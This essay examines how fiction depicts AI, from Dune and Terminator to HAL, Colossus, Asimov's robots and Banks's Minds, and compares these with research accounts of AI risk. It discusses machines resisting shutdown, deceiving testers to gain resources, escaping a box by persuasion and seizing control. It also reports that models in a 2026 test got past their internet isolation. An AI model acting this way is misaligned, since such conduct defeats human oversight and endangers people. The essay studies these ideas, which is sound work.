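The most influential way to hide the machine is to have people defeat it before the story starts. In *Dune*, the war ended thousands of years ago and survives mainly as a commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." Early in the book, a Reverend Mother tests Paul Atreides with pain to find out whether he is fully human. She then tells him that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but "that only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". Paul answers with the commandment. Settecase (2024), in *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?*, quotes the exchange and notes that the ban explains why the book has no robots and makes room for the mentats, people trained to think like computers.

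With the machines gone, power in *Dune* depends on dukes, spies, poison and knives. This lets Herbert write about an interstellar empire in which one gifted young man matters and every plot is one a human author could invent. Readers never see a thinking machine or learn how clever the machines were, how the war went or why the humans won.

Herbert may not have been avoiding a mind he couldn't write. *Dune’s Butlerian Jihad and the future of AI (2026)*, a newspaper column, gives the simpler explanation that he suppressed technology to tell "a deeply human tale". Without testimony like Vinge's, *Dune* shows what the convention looks like but is poor evidence of its cause.

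Frank Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson later told the story of the war against thinking machines in a *Dune* prequel, *The Butlerian Jihad* (2002). To depict the enemy, they created Omnius, a tyrannical computer network, and Erasmus, a robot that performs cruel experiments on human captives out of curiosity. Heroes can hate and outwit such enemies.

Every story set after a war with machines needs enough survivors to form a society. Technology has to have stopped advancing, or somebody would build the machine again and the author would again have to depict it. Events also have to be back on a scale where one person's courage or treachery can change them. The author chooses these conditions for the plot, but within the story they are facts about the war. They imply that the machines left people alive, that people could find and destroy every copy, and that a ban on building more could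 hold for centuries.

A story that needs surviving characters can't show a final loss. Suppose a hundred civilisations build a machine that turns on them, and ninety-five are wiped out. A novelist who wants a saga set a thousand years later must choose one of the other five. Someone who read a hundred of these sagas would find that people had survived in every one, and would learn nothing about the odds. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a compelling scenario makes other endings harder to imagine. If so, these sagas would also make extinction harder to imagine.

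A story can show a final loss by ending with extinction, as *R.U.R.* very nearly does and as Stross says *Accelerando* does, or even by beginning after it. Ray Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains" (1950) follows an automated house that goes on making breakfast after a nuclear war has killed the family, but it is only a few pages long, and its premise would be hard to sustain over a trilogy. Novels set after plagues and nuclear wars need survivors too, even though these disasters involve no superior mind. This weakens any argument that attributes the need for survivors to the difficulty of depicting such minds. The difficulty better explains why characters must not rebuild too much technology after a war with superior machines, whereas survivors of a plague can rebuild everything and readers will welcome it.

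The remake of *Battlestar Galactica*, which began as a miniseries in 2003 and ended in 2009, comes closer than most stories to showing humanity's total defeat. The Cylons, robots that humans built and then fought, return after forty years of peace and destroy twelve planets in a nuclear attack. About fifty thousand people escape in a convoy of ships. The warship that protects them survived because it is old and its commander refused to let anyone network its computers, so the Cylons had no network to break into. A stubborn commander with old equipment can therefore hold out against them. Many of the Cylons look human and are played by human actors. They fall in love, quarrel about God, and are about as intelligent as the people they are chasing. Although the writers killed almost everybody in the first few hours, they still ended the series with a halted technology and a fresh start, as the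 survivors settle on a prehistoric Earth and send their ships into the Sun.

In the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), war machines consume every living thing on Earth, including all humans. But scientists who knew they would lose had built another AI to restore life afterwards and grow new humans from stored cells. The player is a hunter from one of the tribes descended from these new humans, which lets the designers tell a story about people even after humanity's extinction.

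### The Butlerian Jihad in 2025 and 2026

"Butlerian Jihad", Herbert's name for the war he never depicted, has become a political phrase. In January 2025, Johnson (2025) connected the television series *Dune: Prophecy* with the US government's newly announced spending on AI in *Butlerian Jihad*, a programme for the radio station WBUR, and asked what Butler's text could teach listeners about the current boom. Johnson used the phrase mostly to introduce literary history, but the following year it appeared in angrier contexts.

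Some people use the "Butlerian jihad" to call for a popular revolt. *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'* (Pethokoukis, 2026) quotes a recent post in which the critic Émile P. Torres predicted that masses of people would fight the "posthuman elite" in the streets in a "bloody-if-need-be Butlerian jihad". In 2023, the journalist Michael Cuenco had argued in Compact's *We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I* that everyone who stood to lose from AI should ally against those who stood to profit, and that policy should explicitly aim to prevent human-level AI. Weinberg (2026) used the phrase in the title of a podcast, *whither the Butlerian Jihad?*, which welcomed the growing protests against AI and criticised other responses as desperate and counterproductive.

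The 20-year-old man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026 had used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" on the Discord server of the campaign group PauseAI. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that PauseAI said he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. The username shows that he knew the phrase and liked it, but not that a novel gave him his fears about AI, let alone that it led to the attack.

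Others use the phrase half as a joke. When Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026, people on Instagram and X announced that he had declared the Butlerian Jihad. In *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, McBryde (2026) reported this with some amusement, then argued that these people had misread Herbert. In McBryde's view, the Jihad targeted people who used machines to dominate others, rather than the machines themselves. He also pointed out that the character who explains the war to Paul leads an order that profits from the feudal society the war produced, and that in his last reference to the Jihad, many books later, Herbert attributes its force to "mob motivation".

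Opponents of a revolt also use the phrase "Butlerian Jihad." Pethokoukis used it to argue that fear of AI could lead to rash decisions, and recommended the patience of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, whose heroes wait out each crisis while deeper forces bring about a recovery. But those novels are also fiction, and their crises work out well because Asimov decided they would. In The Blaze's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, a conservative writer explained that he did not support a real jihad, although readers had thought he did.

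Commentators noticed these examples because they were striking, so the examples can't show how common the phrase is. They do show that *Dune* has given the debate some of its words. It is harder to say whether the book has changed what anyone believes, since most of the people using the phrase seem to have made up their minds about AI already. These people also say surprisingly little about what a superintelligence would do. They argue about who will own the machines and what the rest of us should do to the owners, which is closer to Herbert's text than to Skynet.

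The phrase does imply an order of events. In *Dune*, the catastrophe comes first, and the survivors pass the law. Pethokoukis noted that the prohibition had reached Washington in a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. But the bill would ban it before anyone has built it, which is the only time a ban would be useful if a superintelligence could do what Bostrom fears.

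### Leaving the room

*Popular Science* accused writers of "leaving the room during the birth of machine sentience" and gave other examples besides *True Names*. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American computer in charge of nuclear weapons starts exchanging data with its Soviet counterpart. Within minutes the two become a single all-knowing entity, and the audience never learns what passed between them. In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet simply "got smart". The 1991 sequel adds that this took about 25 days.

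The magazine complained that these omissions make machine intelligence look effortless and inevitable, as if it "practically wishes itself into being". It quoted the novelist Ramez Naam, who said that nobody who has written real software expects to press a button and watch a program work perfectly and then turn itself into a god. The omissions also encourage the belief that danger begins when the machine becomes self-aware, because all that viewers learn about the change is that the machine "woke up".

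The defence of keeping superintelligence out of sight is that writers are right not to describe what they can't imagine. If Vinge could see only an opaque wall, leaving superintelligence undescribed is more truthful than inventing a monster. Stross never settles whether the Vile Offspring in *Accelerando* are conscious, so the reader at least doesn't pick up a false answer.

Vinge's Law is a good defence of hiding what a superintelligence thinks, but it doesn't justify omitting the scenes that *Colossus* and *The Terminator* leave out, in which people build the machine before it is cleverer than they are. They choose what it is for, test it, argue over the results and decide whether to switch it on. Alignment would succeed or fail at this stage, and an ordinary novelist could write about it without breaking Vinge's Law because the characters are all human.

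Vinge briefly shows a superintelligence waking at the start of *A Fire Upon the Deep*. His researchers know that old archives can be dangerous, but they believe they are being careful and only looking around. By the time they realise what they have woken, all they can do is put the children on a ship.

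## How close is Skynet to the danger that researchers describe?

*The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) mostly show robots chasing people. Skynet, the military computer that starts the war, stays offscreen, and viewers learn about it mainly from two short speeches. People who worry about AI have argued for years over whether Skynet resembles the danger they have in mind, and at least one of them misremembered the plot.

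In the first film, Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, tells Sarah Connor that the military had connected new defence computers to everything and trusted them to run it all. The system then "got smart" and "saw all people as a threat", including those on its own side. It decided in a microsecond to exterminate humanity.

In the sequel, a reprogrammed Terminator gives a different account. The government removes human decisions from strategic defence, Skynet learns "at a geometric rate", and on 29 August 1997 it becomes self-aware. "In a panic, they try to pull the plug," the robot says. Skynet responds by firing missiles at Russia, because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America. In *The case for Terminator analogies* (Slow Boring, 2022), the journalist Matthew Yglesias found that this version portrays Skynet more sympathetically, because people really do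 threaten it, whereas in the first film it concludes on its own that they are a threat.

Neither speech mentions hatred. Skynet's motive looks more like instrumental convergence. Bostrom's sand-counting AI would resist a shutdown so that it could keep counting, and Yglesias explains that Skynet can't achieve its goals if it's dead. But neither speech includes those goals, so a viewer could easily conclude that Skynet just wants to live.

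### Skynet, HAL and Colossus

Two older film computers have clearer goals. HAL 9000 runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and Colossus controls the American nuclear arsenal in *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. The table's last column gives the account Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend, which not every alignment researcher shares.

| | Skynet | HAL 9000 | Colossus | Research account |
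|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Survival, with no further goal mentioned | Completing the mission | Preventing war, as its makers intended | Almost any goal, with survival and resources as means |
| What sets it off | Self-awareness, then an attempt to shut it down | Conflicting orders, then the crew's plan to disconnect it | Discovering its Soviet counterpart, then people cutting the link between them | No special event; it acts when it expects to succeed |
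| How its intelligence appears | Characters describe it; it has robots and a time machine | It plays chess, converses and reads lips | It produces new mathematics and sees through its makers' tricks | People can predict the result better than the method |
| How the contest ends | The human resistance wins the war | An astronaut disconnects it | It rules the world | People lose, perhaps before they notice a contest |

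HAL must give the astronauts accurate information but also hide the purpose of their mission from them. In *Forget Skynet*, Rojas (2026) quotes an early screenplay in which Mission Control blames an "incompatible conflict" between these instructions. HAL kills the crew because they have become an obstacle to the mission, and Rojas considers this a more useful warning than Skynet's war. Rojas also reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls isolating them from the internet and into other organisations' systems, partly because some of them kept looking for riskier ways to finish their tasks. This behaviour is closer to HAL putting its mission first than to Skynet declaring war.

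Colossus fits the research account best. Its makers told it to prevent war, and it does so by taking control of everyone who could start one. When they cut its link to the Soviet machine, it launches missiles until they restore the link. It also discovers their secret attempt to disarm it. The film ends with Colossus in charge, promising to abolish famine and disease and predicting that people will come to love it. The ending is bleak for Hollywood, but Colossus still wants people alive, and a machine with a less humane goal would have no such reason to keep them.

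### The quarrel over the comparison

In March 2021, on the podcast *The Weeds*, Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI risk, whether it was "for real". She said that AI risk doesn't look much like *Terminator*. She thought stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the problem, because anyone thinking of them would find the problem ridiculous.

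The podcaster Sam Harris called the Terminator scenario a "cartoon fear" in a conversation with Yudkowsky, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). Harris said the real concern was alignment, not machines becoming spontaneously malicious. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that nobody sensible on his side expected computer chips to break the laws of physics and acquire a wish to hurt people. Dylan Matthews's article "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." made a similar case in Vox.

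A pseudonymous writer, skluug, answered all of them in 2022 with a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI risk is like Terminator*. Skluug reduced the case for worrying to two steps, both of which are in the films: people may build an AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Skluug then quoted the two speeches to show that the films don't portray Skynet as loathing humanity. People might be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine character calls humanity a plague, or of AM, the computer that torments the last humans in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". Matthews had also described *The Terminator* as though people built Skynet to slaughter other people. He took the correction well and admitted he hadn't seen the film in a while.

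On Skynet's motive, skluug was right. Piper, Harris and Matthews had all thought about AI much more than most viewers have, yet they mistakenly associated the film with malice that its characters never mention. Perhaps they were describing what the public takes from it. But people attribute spite even to printers, and if viewers likewise supply the hatred themselves when they see a machine killing people, scriptwriters may be less responsible than they appear for the belief that a dangerous machine hates us.

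Matthews had based his article on *What failure looks like* (2019), an online essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The essay begins with the "stereotyped image of AI catastrophe", in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Christiano thought failure would probably look different, and described two versions. In the first, machine learning makes society much better at getting whatever it can measure, and things go slowly wrong because what people can measure isn't quite what they want. In the second, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, and these eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

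Matthews presented Christiano's second scenario as an alternative to *The Terminator*. He took "influence" to mean persuasion, so his version featured machines that give people advice after society has collapsed. Christiano replied that this was a mistake. He meant something much broader by "influence", with "controls the military" as a central example, and he said that the second part of his essay "really is more like Terminator". He couldn't tell whether the misreading had led to Vox's anti-Terminator angle or resulted from it.

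### A fight that people can win

Skluug accepted that the films show a broadly fair fight and that the machines never do anything very clever. Skynet has a time machine, but uses it to send a single robot to Los Angeles, where the robot looks up Sarah Connor in the phone book. Turning Russia's missiles on America is a better plan, but viewers only hear about it, and any competent strategist could have thought of it. Skluug's answer was that this makes the real danger "worse than Terminator", since a film has to give the humans a chance.

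Twenty years earlier, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had named this problem good-story bias, the tendency to judge futures more likely because they would make an entertaining story. People get many of their ideas about the future from films and novels, so entertaining futures come to seem familiar and realistic. Heroes who fight off robot warriors are fun to watch. LessWrong's *Good-Story Bias* gives the contrasting example of a disaster that kills everyone quickly and without warning, which would make a boring story.

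Bostrom's remedy was to raise our probability estimates for boring scenarios and lower them for dramatic ones. He thought this might increase the total probability we assign to an existential disaster, meaning one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Someone who watches *The Terminator* and dismisses the whole idea as far-fetched is probably right about the robot war but might be wrong about a sudden defeat with no war. That outcome may seem even less likely only because nobody has filmed it.

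Correcting for good-story bias has a limit, because good outcomes can be boring too. Engineers might spend decades finding each fault in their AI systems early and fixing it, which would make a poor film. The bias is a reason to distrust the close contest in *The Terminator*, but we can't infer from it whether extinction or decades of routine fixes is more likely.

The fair fight is also not good evidence that the difficulty of depicting superior minds shaped these films. A one-sided defeat is easy to write, because everyone can die in the opening scene. Writers avoid it because it's dull, and they give human armies evenly matched opponents for the same reason. Vinge's Law explains only why Skynet fights so badly once the war has started. The scriptwriters could give it a time machine just by saying it had one, but they had to work out how it would use the machine.

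The fair fight also makes the off switch look more useful than it may be. Harris said that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, an earlier guest on his podcast, had proposed unplugging or shooting a troublesome AI. Yudkowsky suggested that Tyson imagine himself inside the box, smarter than the person outside with the gun. Tyson wouldn't begin by demanding money and an internet connection in that position.

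Yudkowsky once tried to demonstrate that an AI could persuade a person to release it. When a member of a mailing list said he could always refuse to let an AI out, Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a text chat lasting a couple of hours, and to pay him $10 if he still hadn't let it out. The list member let it out. The man who ran the list had seen this and still thought that not even a superintelligence could persuade him, but he let Yudkowsky out too, despite a $20 reward for refusing.

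Two games against a human persuader are weak evidence about machines, and Yudkowsky won only one of three later games at higher stakes. His condition that the conversations stay secret is more relevant here. He told Harris that the secrecy was the point, because people facing a smarter mind can't foresee everything it might try. It also spared him the novelist's problem, because if he had published the conversations, readers would have judged the particular arguments, and many would have been certain that those arguments wouldn't have worked on them.

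### Robot soldiers and the moment of waking

Most people remember Skynet as a metal skeleton with a gun, but it does most of its killing with nuclear missiles before the skeletons appear. Yglesias found a BBC article that reassured readers partly by saying that real AI was a long way from being able to control a body. He called this a red herring, since a computer can obviously fire a missile. Christiano expected armed machines to matter in his second scenario, but he thought people would be in trouble by then with or without a literal robot army. Avoiding building androids would therefore not be enough to keep people safe.

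Skynet's awakening, which the Terminator dates to 2.14 a.m., is misleading in a different way. Yudkowsky told Harris that AI systems in factories won't spontaneously wake up. The first machine with general intelligence will come from a laboratory that is trying to build one, just as the first aeroplane didn't assemble itself in a junk heap. Skynet's operators panic because they can tell that something has changed, but the people in that laboratory may not see anything alarming. Yudkowsky argued that a machine that understood people would realise that they would give it more resources if they believed it was nice. It might deceive them to get those resources, as a conman deceives people to get their money, without having any taste for deception itself.

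*Terminator 2* therefore encourages viewers to expect a warning. But Yglesias drew the sensible conclusion from the same scene that people need to get the design right before they switch the machine on, because Skynet's operators try to shut it down too late.

### Are the films and the researchers making the same mistake?

Other critics accept that Skynet resembles what AI safety researchers fear, but think the films and the researchers are both wrong. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, complained of a "natural law of science fiction". Under this law, any sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive, which will probably include ruling us. They gave HAL and Skynet as examples.

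Their explanation was evolutionary. Humans descend from primates that used intelligence to win status and mates, so we assume that intelligence and the desire to dominate go together. They suggested that we might not assume this if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

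The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He compared the fear of a takeover to worrying that jets, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He argued that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

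Pinker's objection is a good one to a story in which a computer becomes clever and therefore wants to live, but it is an odd one to make to Bostrom, who agrees with most of it. Pinker wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and the orthogonality thesis depends on the same distinction. The two disagree about whether a machine needs a survival instinct to protect itself. Yudkowsky quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a robot whose only goal is to bring coffee: "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead". Deep Blue had no instincts either, but it defended its king because losing the king would lose the game.

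Zador and LeCun's phrase "whatever goals we set for it" also assumes that engineers can solve the alignment problem, which is how to reliably give a machine the goal they have in mind.

Pinker also considered the stories about an AI that turns the universe into paperclips "self-refuting", because they require engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but can't understand a simple request. Yudkowsky partly agreed about the engineers. He said that nobody at Google is dumb enough to tell an AI to make paperclips, and that scriptwriters invent such blunders because "the story conflict requires that somebody be stupid". In his own version, the builders try to give the machine a sensible goal, but the training goes wrong in some way they can't see,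 and the machine ends up with a worthless goal.

Pinker's point about the simple request is weaker against that version. The machine may fully understand what its builders wanted and still not be trying to do it, much as a tax lawyer can understand what Parliament intended while looking for a way round it. Testing would catch some of these machines, but it would be less reliable with one that could detect that it was being tested and predict what the testers hoped to see.

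Amanda Gefter's Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) takes the objection further. Gefter begins with a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television, in which GPT-4 tricked a worker into solving an "I am not a robot" puzzle by pretending to have poor eyesight. She calls Harari's version "wildly misleading" because people had intervened in the test. She then discusses the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's argument that an AI would acquire self-preservation as a subgoal, a step towards its other goals.

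The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told her that an AI could care about its survival only if it had something like a body, whose parts depend on one another and would fall apart without constant upkeep. Living things care because they are always at risk of dying, whereas a chatbot continues to exist whatever it says. On this view, survival has to be the core goal. A machine with that goal would be less useful than today's, because it would sometimes refuse work to save its energy. Di Paolo used to tell his students that they probably couldn't send such a robot to Mars, because it would find the trip too risky and tell them to go instead.

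Di Paolo may be right about caring, but Hinton's argument, like Russell's, requires only a machine that plans and can recognise that a shutdown would ruin its plan. It doesn't depend on whether the machine minds being switched off. Gefter also interviewed the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who thinks there is a lot of magical thinking about AI but accepts that a system could do harm without an inner life. Mitchell said that systems with access to your bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

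The projection objection is therefore strongest against Skynet, whose only visible aim is to survive. It is weaker against HAL and very weak against the coffee robot. How closely real AI systems will resemble a planner with a fixed goal remains uncertain and cannot be learned from films.

### Ridicule or a place to start?

People who disagree about much else in AI share a dislike of news articles illustrated with the Terminator. LeCun said in 2017 that press articles about AI used to carry a picture of the Terminator "100 percent" of the time, though he thought this was becoming less common, according to The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*. In 2018, Yudkowsky told Harris that "all of us on all sides of this issue" were annoyed with journalists who put a Terminator picture on every article.

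The media still compare AI risk to Skynet, despite complaints about the comparison. TNW's *A beginner's guide to the AI apocalypse* (2019) used *The Terminator* to introduce misaligned objectives, explaining that the robots want to destroy humanity "because we accidentally told them to". VICE's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* joked that the film was starting to feel like a manual for obliterating a civilisation. Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) covered the long history of killer AI in cinema in *Cineplexity*, a September film segment for the American broadcaster NPR, under a headline saying that Hollywood "saw it coming".

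Piper worried that the comparison makes serious people laugh. Skluug thought that denying the resemblance was worse. An advocate who says that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describes machines wiping out humanity, will leave the audience wondering whether they have misunderstood or the speaker is hiding something. Skluug called the denial "fundamentally dishonest" but later conceded that this was too strong. Whether one thing is "like" another is partly a matter of opinion, and busy people often decide within seconds whether an idea deserves a hearing.

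Skluug's evidence that films can help came from the philosopher Toby Ord, who credited two 1998 films about objects from space hitting the Earth, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, with helping to win political support for tracking asteroids. But Ord's account starts with a real comet that had struck Jupiter a few years earlier and been in the news. Nobody can say how much the films added, and Ord doubted that this success could be repeated for other risks.

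Yglesias offered a practical compromise. He imagined an AI safety researcher at a party who is asked whether the job is about something like the Terminator. The researcher replies "Basically!" and then explains that nobody is worried about androids with shotguns, only about a computer designed to defend the country deciding that humanity is the threat. Yglesias also liked the third film, *Rise of the Machines* (2003), for showing that blowing up one laboratory only delays Skynet, because armed forces that fear their rivals will keep building such systems. He was less persuasive when he argued that the films must be useful because they annoy researchers who aren't worried about AI, since a film can annoy those researchers and still mislead everyone else.

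The comparison seems defensible as a starting point if the speaker immediately corrects the ending. It conveys that a machine could turn on its makers even though nobody wanted it to, which is the part people find hardest to take seriously. But it also suggests a war that humans could win, and most listeners will remember the war better than the correction. Neither side in the quarrel tested its advice on an audience, although other researchers have since measured how such stories affect people's opinions of AI.

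The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other dangers, has tried to change the stories told about AI. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures programme, said that when it began campaigning on AI, every article about its work featured the Terminator. She said people imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", whereas real AI systems have no malevolence.

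The institute has since run a Worldbuilding Competition, in which teams invent futures with friendly AI. In one entry, a central AI shares out goods fairly, and in another, artificial governments argue for peace. The institute also helped set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, for television scripts in which people use AI fairly, and began work on a free course in worldbuilding. Javorsky said that people can't mitigate risks they can't imagine.

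The script that won the first Blue Sky contest, in 2022, is set in a town where AI serves every resident equally. A once-in-a-generation murder then shakes the town. The writer needed a plot, and an AI that works perfectly doesn't supply one, so the conflict comes from a human crime. The script has no Terminator-like AI, but it starts with the alignment problem already solved.

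## What do stories of benevolent machines take for granted?

Isaac Asimov began writing robot stories in 1939, tired of reading about robots that destroyed their makers. He thought engineers would make robots safe as a matter of course, just as they put handles on knives. In "Runaround" (1942) he set out the safeguards as the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot must not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws.

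Asimov mostly used the laws to make things go wrong. In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool whose surroundings could damage it. They give the order casually, so Speedy has only a weak reason to obey, and the manufacturer has strengthened its self-protection because it was expensive. At a certain distance from the pool, the order and the self-protection balance, and Speedy runs in circles. One of the engineers gets it back by walking out into the deadly heat, because a robot's duty to protect a human in danger overrides everything else.

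The story is a fair warning that rules can look complete and still fail in a situation nobody thought of. But Speedy is trying to follow the laws throughout, and the rescue works only because he cares whether the engineer dies. Asimov's engineers have already solved the harder problem of making a robot care about its rules, so what remains is a puzzle about wording and weighting that a clever expert can solve by the end.

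Asimov later said that the ambiguity of the Three Laws of Robotics had kept him supplied with plots. He needed laws that kept his robots from being villains but still left enough problems for a story. Speedy, the robot in "Runaround," isn't a superior mind, so neither need had much to do with the difficulty of depicting one.

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four machines known as the Machines plan the world's economy, and war and unemployment have ended. Then small errors appear, such as a steel company producing too much and a canal in Mexico falling behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are making the errors themselves so that the Society's members lose their positions. The Machines must not let humanity come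 to harm, and humanity would suffer without them, so they have to protect themselves first. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

Asimov wrote a case of instrumental convergence decades before Bostrom described it. The Machines' goal is kind, but it still gives them reasons to preserve themselves, weaken their opponents and hide what they are doing. Asimov also doesn't show their reasoning. When Byerley asks about the errors, he learns only that the matter admits of no explanation. Calvin says only the Machines know what is ultimately good for humanity, and whether it involves cities or farms.

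Calvin's evidence, though, is some odd production figures, a few sidelined opponents and the machines' refusal to explain. Machines that were quietly taking over for their own purposes could have produced all of it. Calvin rules that out because she trusts the First Law, which readers accept because Asimov wrote it into the story.

### The Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks set a series of novels, beginning with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), in the Culture, a civilisation ruled by kind machines. It has about thirty trillion people, no money and no laws, and machines do all the work nobody wants to do. Its most powerful citizens are the Minds, AIs that run its starships and most of its giant ring-shaped habitats. In his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) explained that anyone can propose a referendum on anything, and that humans and machines have one vote each. A murderer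 is offered treatment, and a drone follows them for life to make sure they don't kill again.

Banks let the Minds talk, which most writers avoid when depicting superintelligence. He gave them names like *Just Read the Instructions* and made them funny. *Excession* (1996), the novel with the most conversation between Minds, presents their messages as a mixture of codes, headings and jokes. *A matrix-like shower of numbers, text, esoteric syntax, and witty repartee* (Richard, 2026) quotes the critic Peter Tieryas, who called hearing the Minds talk part of the novel's joy.

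The jokes make the Minds good company, but they don't show much superhuman thinking. Vice's *Why Are Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg Reading Utopian Sci-Fi?* identifies the book's most quoted line as a Mind's complaint about the "glacial slowness" of humans, who take an age to open their mouths and say something inane. The joke is about speed, which is only Vinge's weak superhumanity. The style is also easy to imitate. Richard, writing about reports of AI agents that chat in a strange dialect, thought some of their coinages, such as "The Ledger Remembers", would make good names for Culture ships. He added that naming the ships was not the same as taking over the galaxy with them.

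Banks keeps the Minds' cleverest work off the page. In *Excession*, he describes their favourite pastime, inventing universes with different physical laws, mainly by insisting that humans couldn't imagine it. The plot concerns an object as far beyond the Minds as they are beyond people. It baffles them, so they argue, guess and scheme against one another much as human characters would. Banks could make the Minds his main characters because he had put something above them that he didn't have to explain.

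His other novels mostly follow people at the edges of the Culture. *Consider Phlebas* is about Horza, one of its enemies, and *Use of Weapons* (1990) is about Zakalwe, a mercenary it employs. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Minds send Gurgeh, a brilliant board game player, to the cruel Empire of Azad, where people compete for high office in an enormously complicated game. Near the end, Gurgeh learns that the Minds manipulated him too, and that they arranged his journey to bring down the empire. The reader can follow their plan once somebody explains it, and it works because Banks decided it would.

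Banks told Strange Horizons in 2010 that he had an "ultimate warrior", Zakalwe, whom he wanted to put on the side of the good guys, so he needed good guys who would employ such a man. He also found British science fiction too miserable and American science fiction too right-wing. On this account, the Minds' benevolence came from a plot problem and from Banks's socialism, not from an inability to write them otherwise. Their kindness does help the novelist, since a superintelligence that looks after people leaves people to write about. But the difficulty of depicting superintelligence better explains why the Minds talk so much more than they think on the page.

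### Why are the Minds good?

Banks did offer reasons in his 1994 essay, which is more than most writers of friendly machines have done.

Banks began his explanation with need. The Culture's founders lived in ships and habitats that depended on one another to survive, and its AIs and humans faced that struggle together. Butler had likewise expected machines to treat people well for as long as they needed human hands. But the Culture's machines stopped needing humans thousands of years before the novels take place. Banks wrote that starships no longer need humans to run them, and that people on board rank "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Need alone therefore can't explain why the Minds are still kind.

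In Banks's account, nearly all of the Culture's AIs were designed by other AIs, within broad limits. The designers make them want to live, to experience things and to understand, and to enjoy their own thoughts. None of this requires being nice to people. A machine could satisfy all of these desires by studying humans in a laboratory, as Erasmus does in the *Dune* prequel. Banks must have meant the designers to pass on something like decency as well, and in a civilisation of decent machines they presumably would. But each generation can only pass on what it has, so the machines' decency depends on the first generation. Banks left the Culture's early history vague and told Strange Horizons that he had never worked it out.

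Banks's best-known reason why a machine wouldn't fill the universe with copies of itself is boredom. It could do so, he wrote, but "where is the fun in that?" Interest comes from the unknown, so a universe of identical copies would leave nothing to find out. He thought only humans were frightened of such machines, because we half understand obsession, and that an AI would find the idea mad and boring.

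Banks in effect argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would share his taste for variety. This fits the Minds, whose designers made them curious, but he extended it to "any self-respecting AI", which conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's machine that counts the sand on Boracay doesn't get bored. Boredom helps animals give up on an empty hole and dig somewhere else, and an engineer might well want to give a machine something similar. But the machine could be curious about better ways of counting and still never wonder whether to count.

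His treatment of resources has the same gap. He calculated that the matter in a planet the size of Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals, each able to hold up to 50 billion people. Together they could house 75 trillion, two and a half times the Culture's population. The Culture would consider dismantling a planet "delinquent" and never does it. It uses comets, asteroids and dust, because they supply all the material it needs and because the average Mind finds this economy beautiful. The machines in Stross's *Accelerando* make the same calculation and dismantle the planets. When resources are plentiful, a machine gives up little by sparing people or planets, but it still has to care about them at least a little to do so.

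Banks expected accidents. Occasionally a self-copying machine gets loose in his galaxy, and minds of "a more rounded wit" stop it, though they would prefer to adjust its software and make friends. The Culture's way of making AIs also produces a few that turn out badly, and it offers them a redesign, a more limited role or supervised exile. This arrangement is sensible if most of the machines are sound and can recognise the ones that aren't, but it wouldn't help if they all had the same fault.

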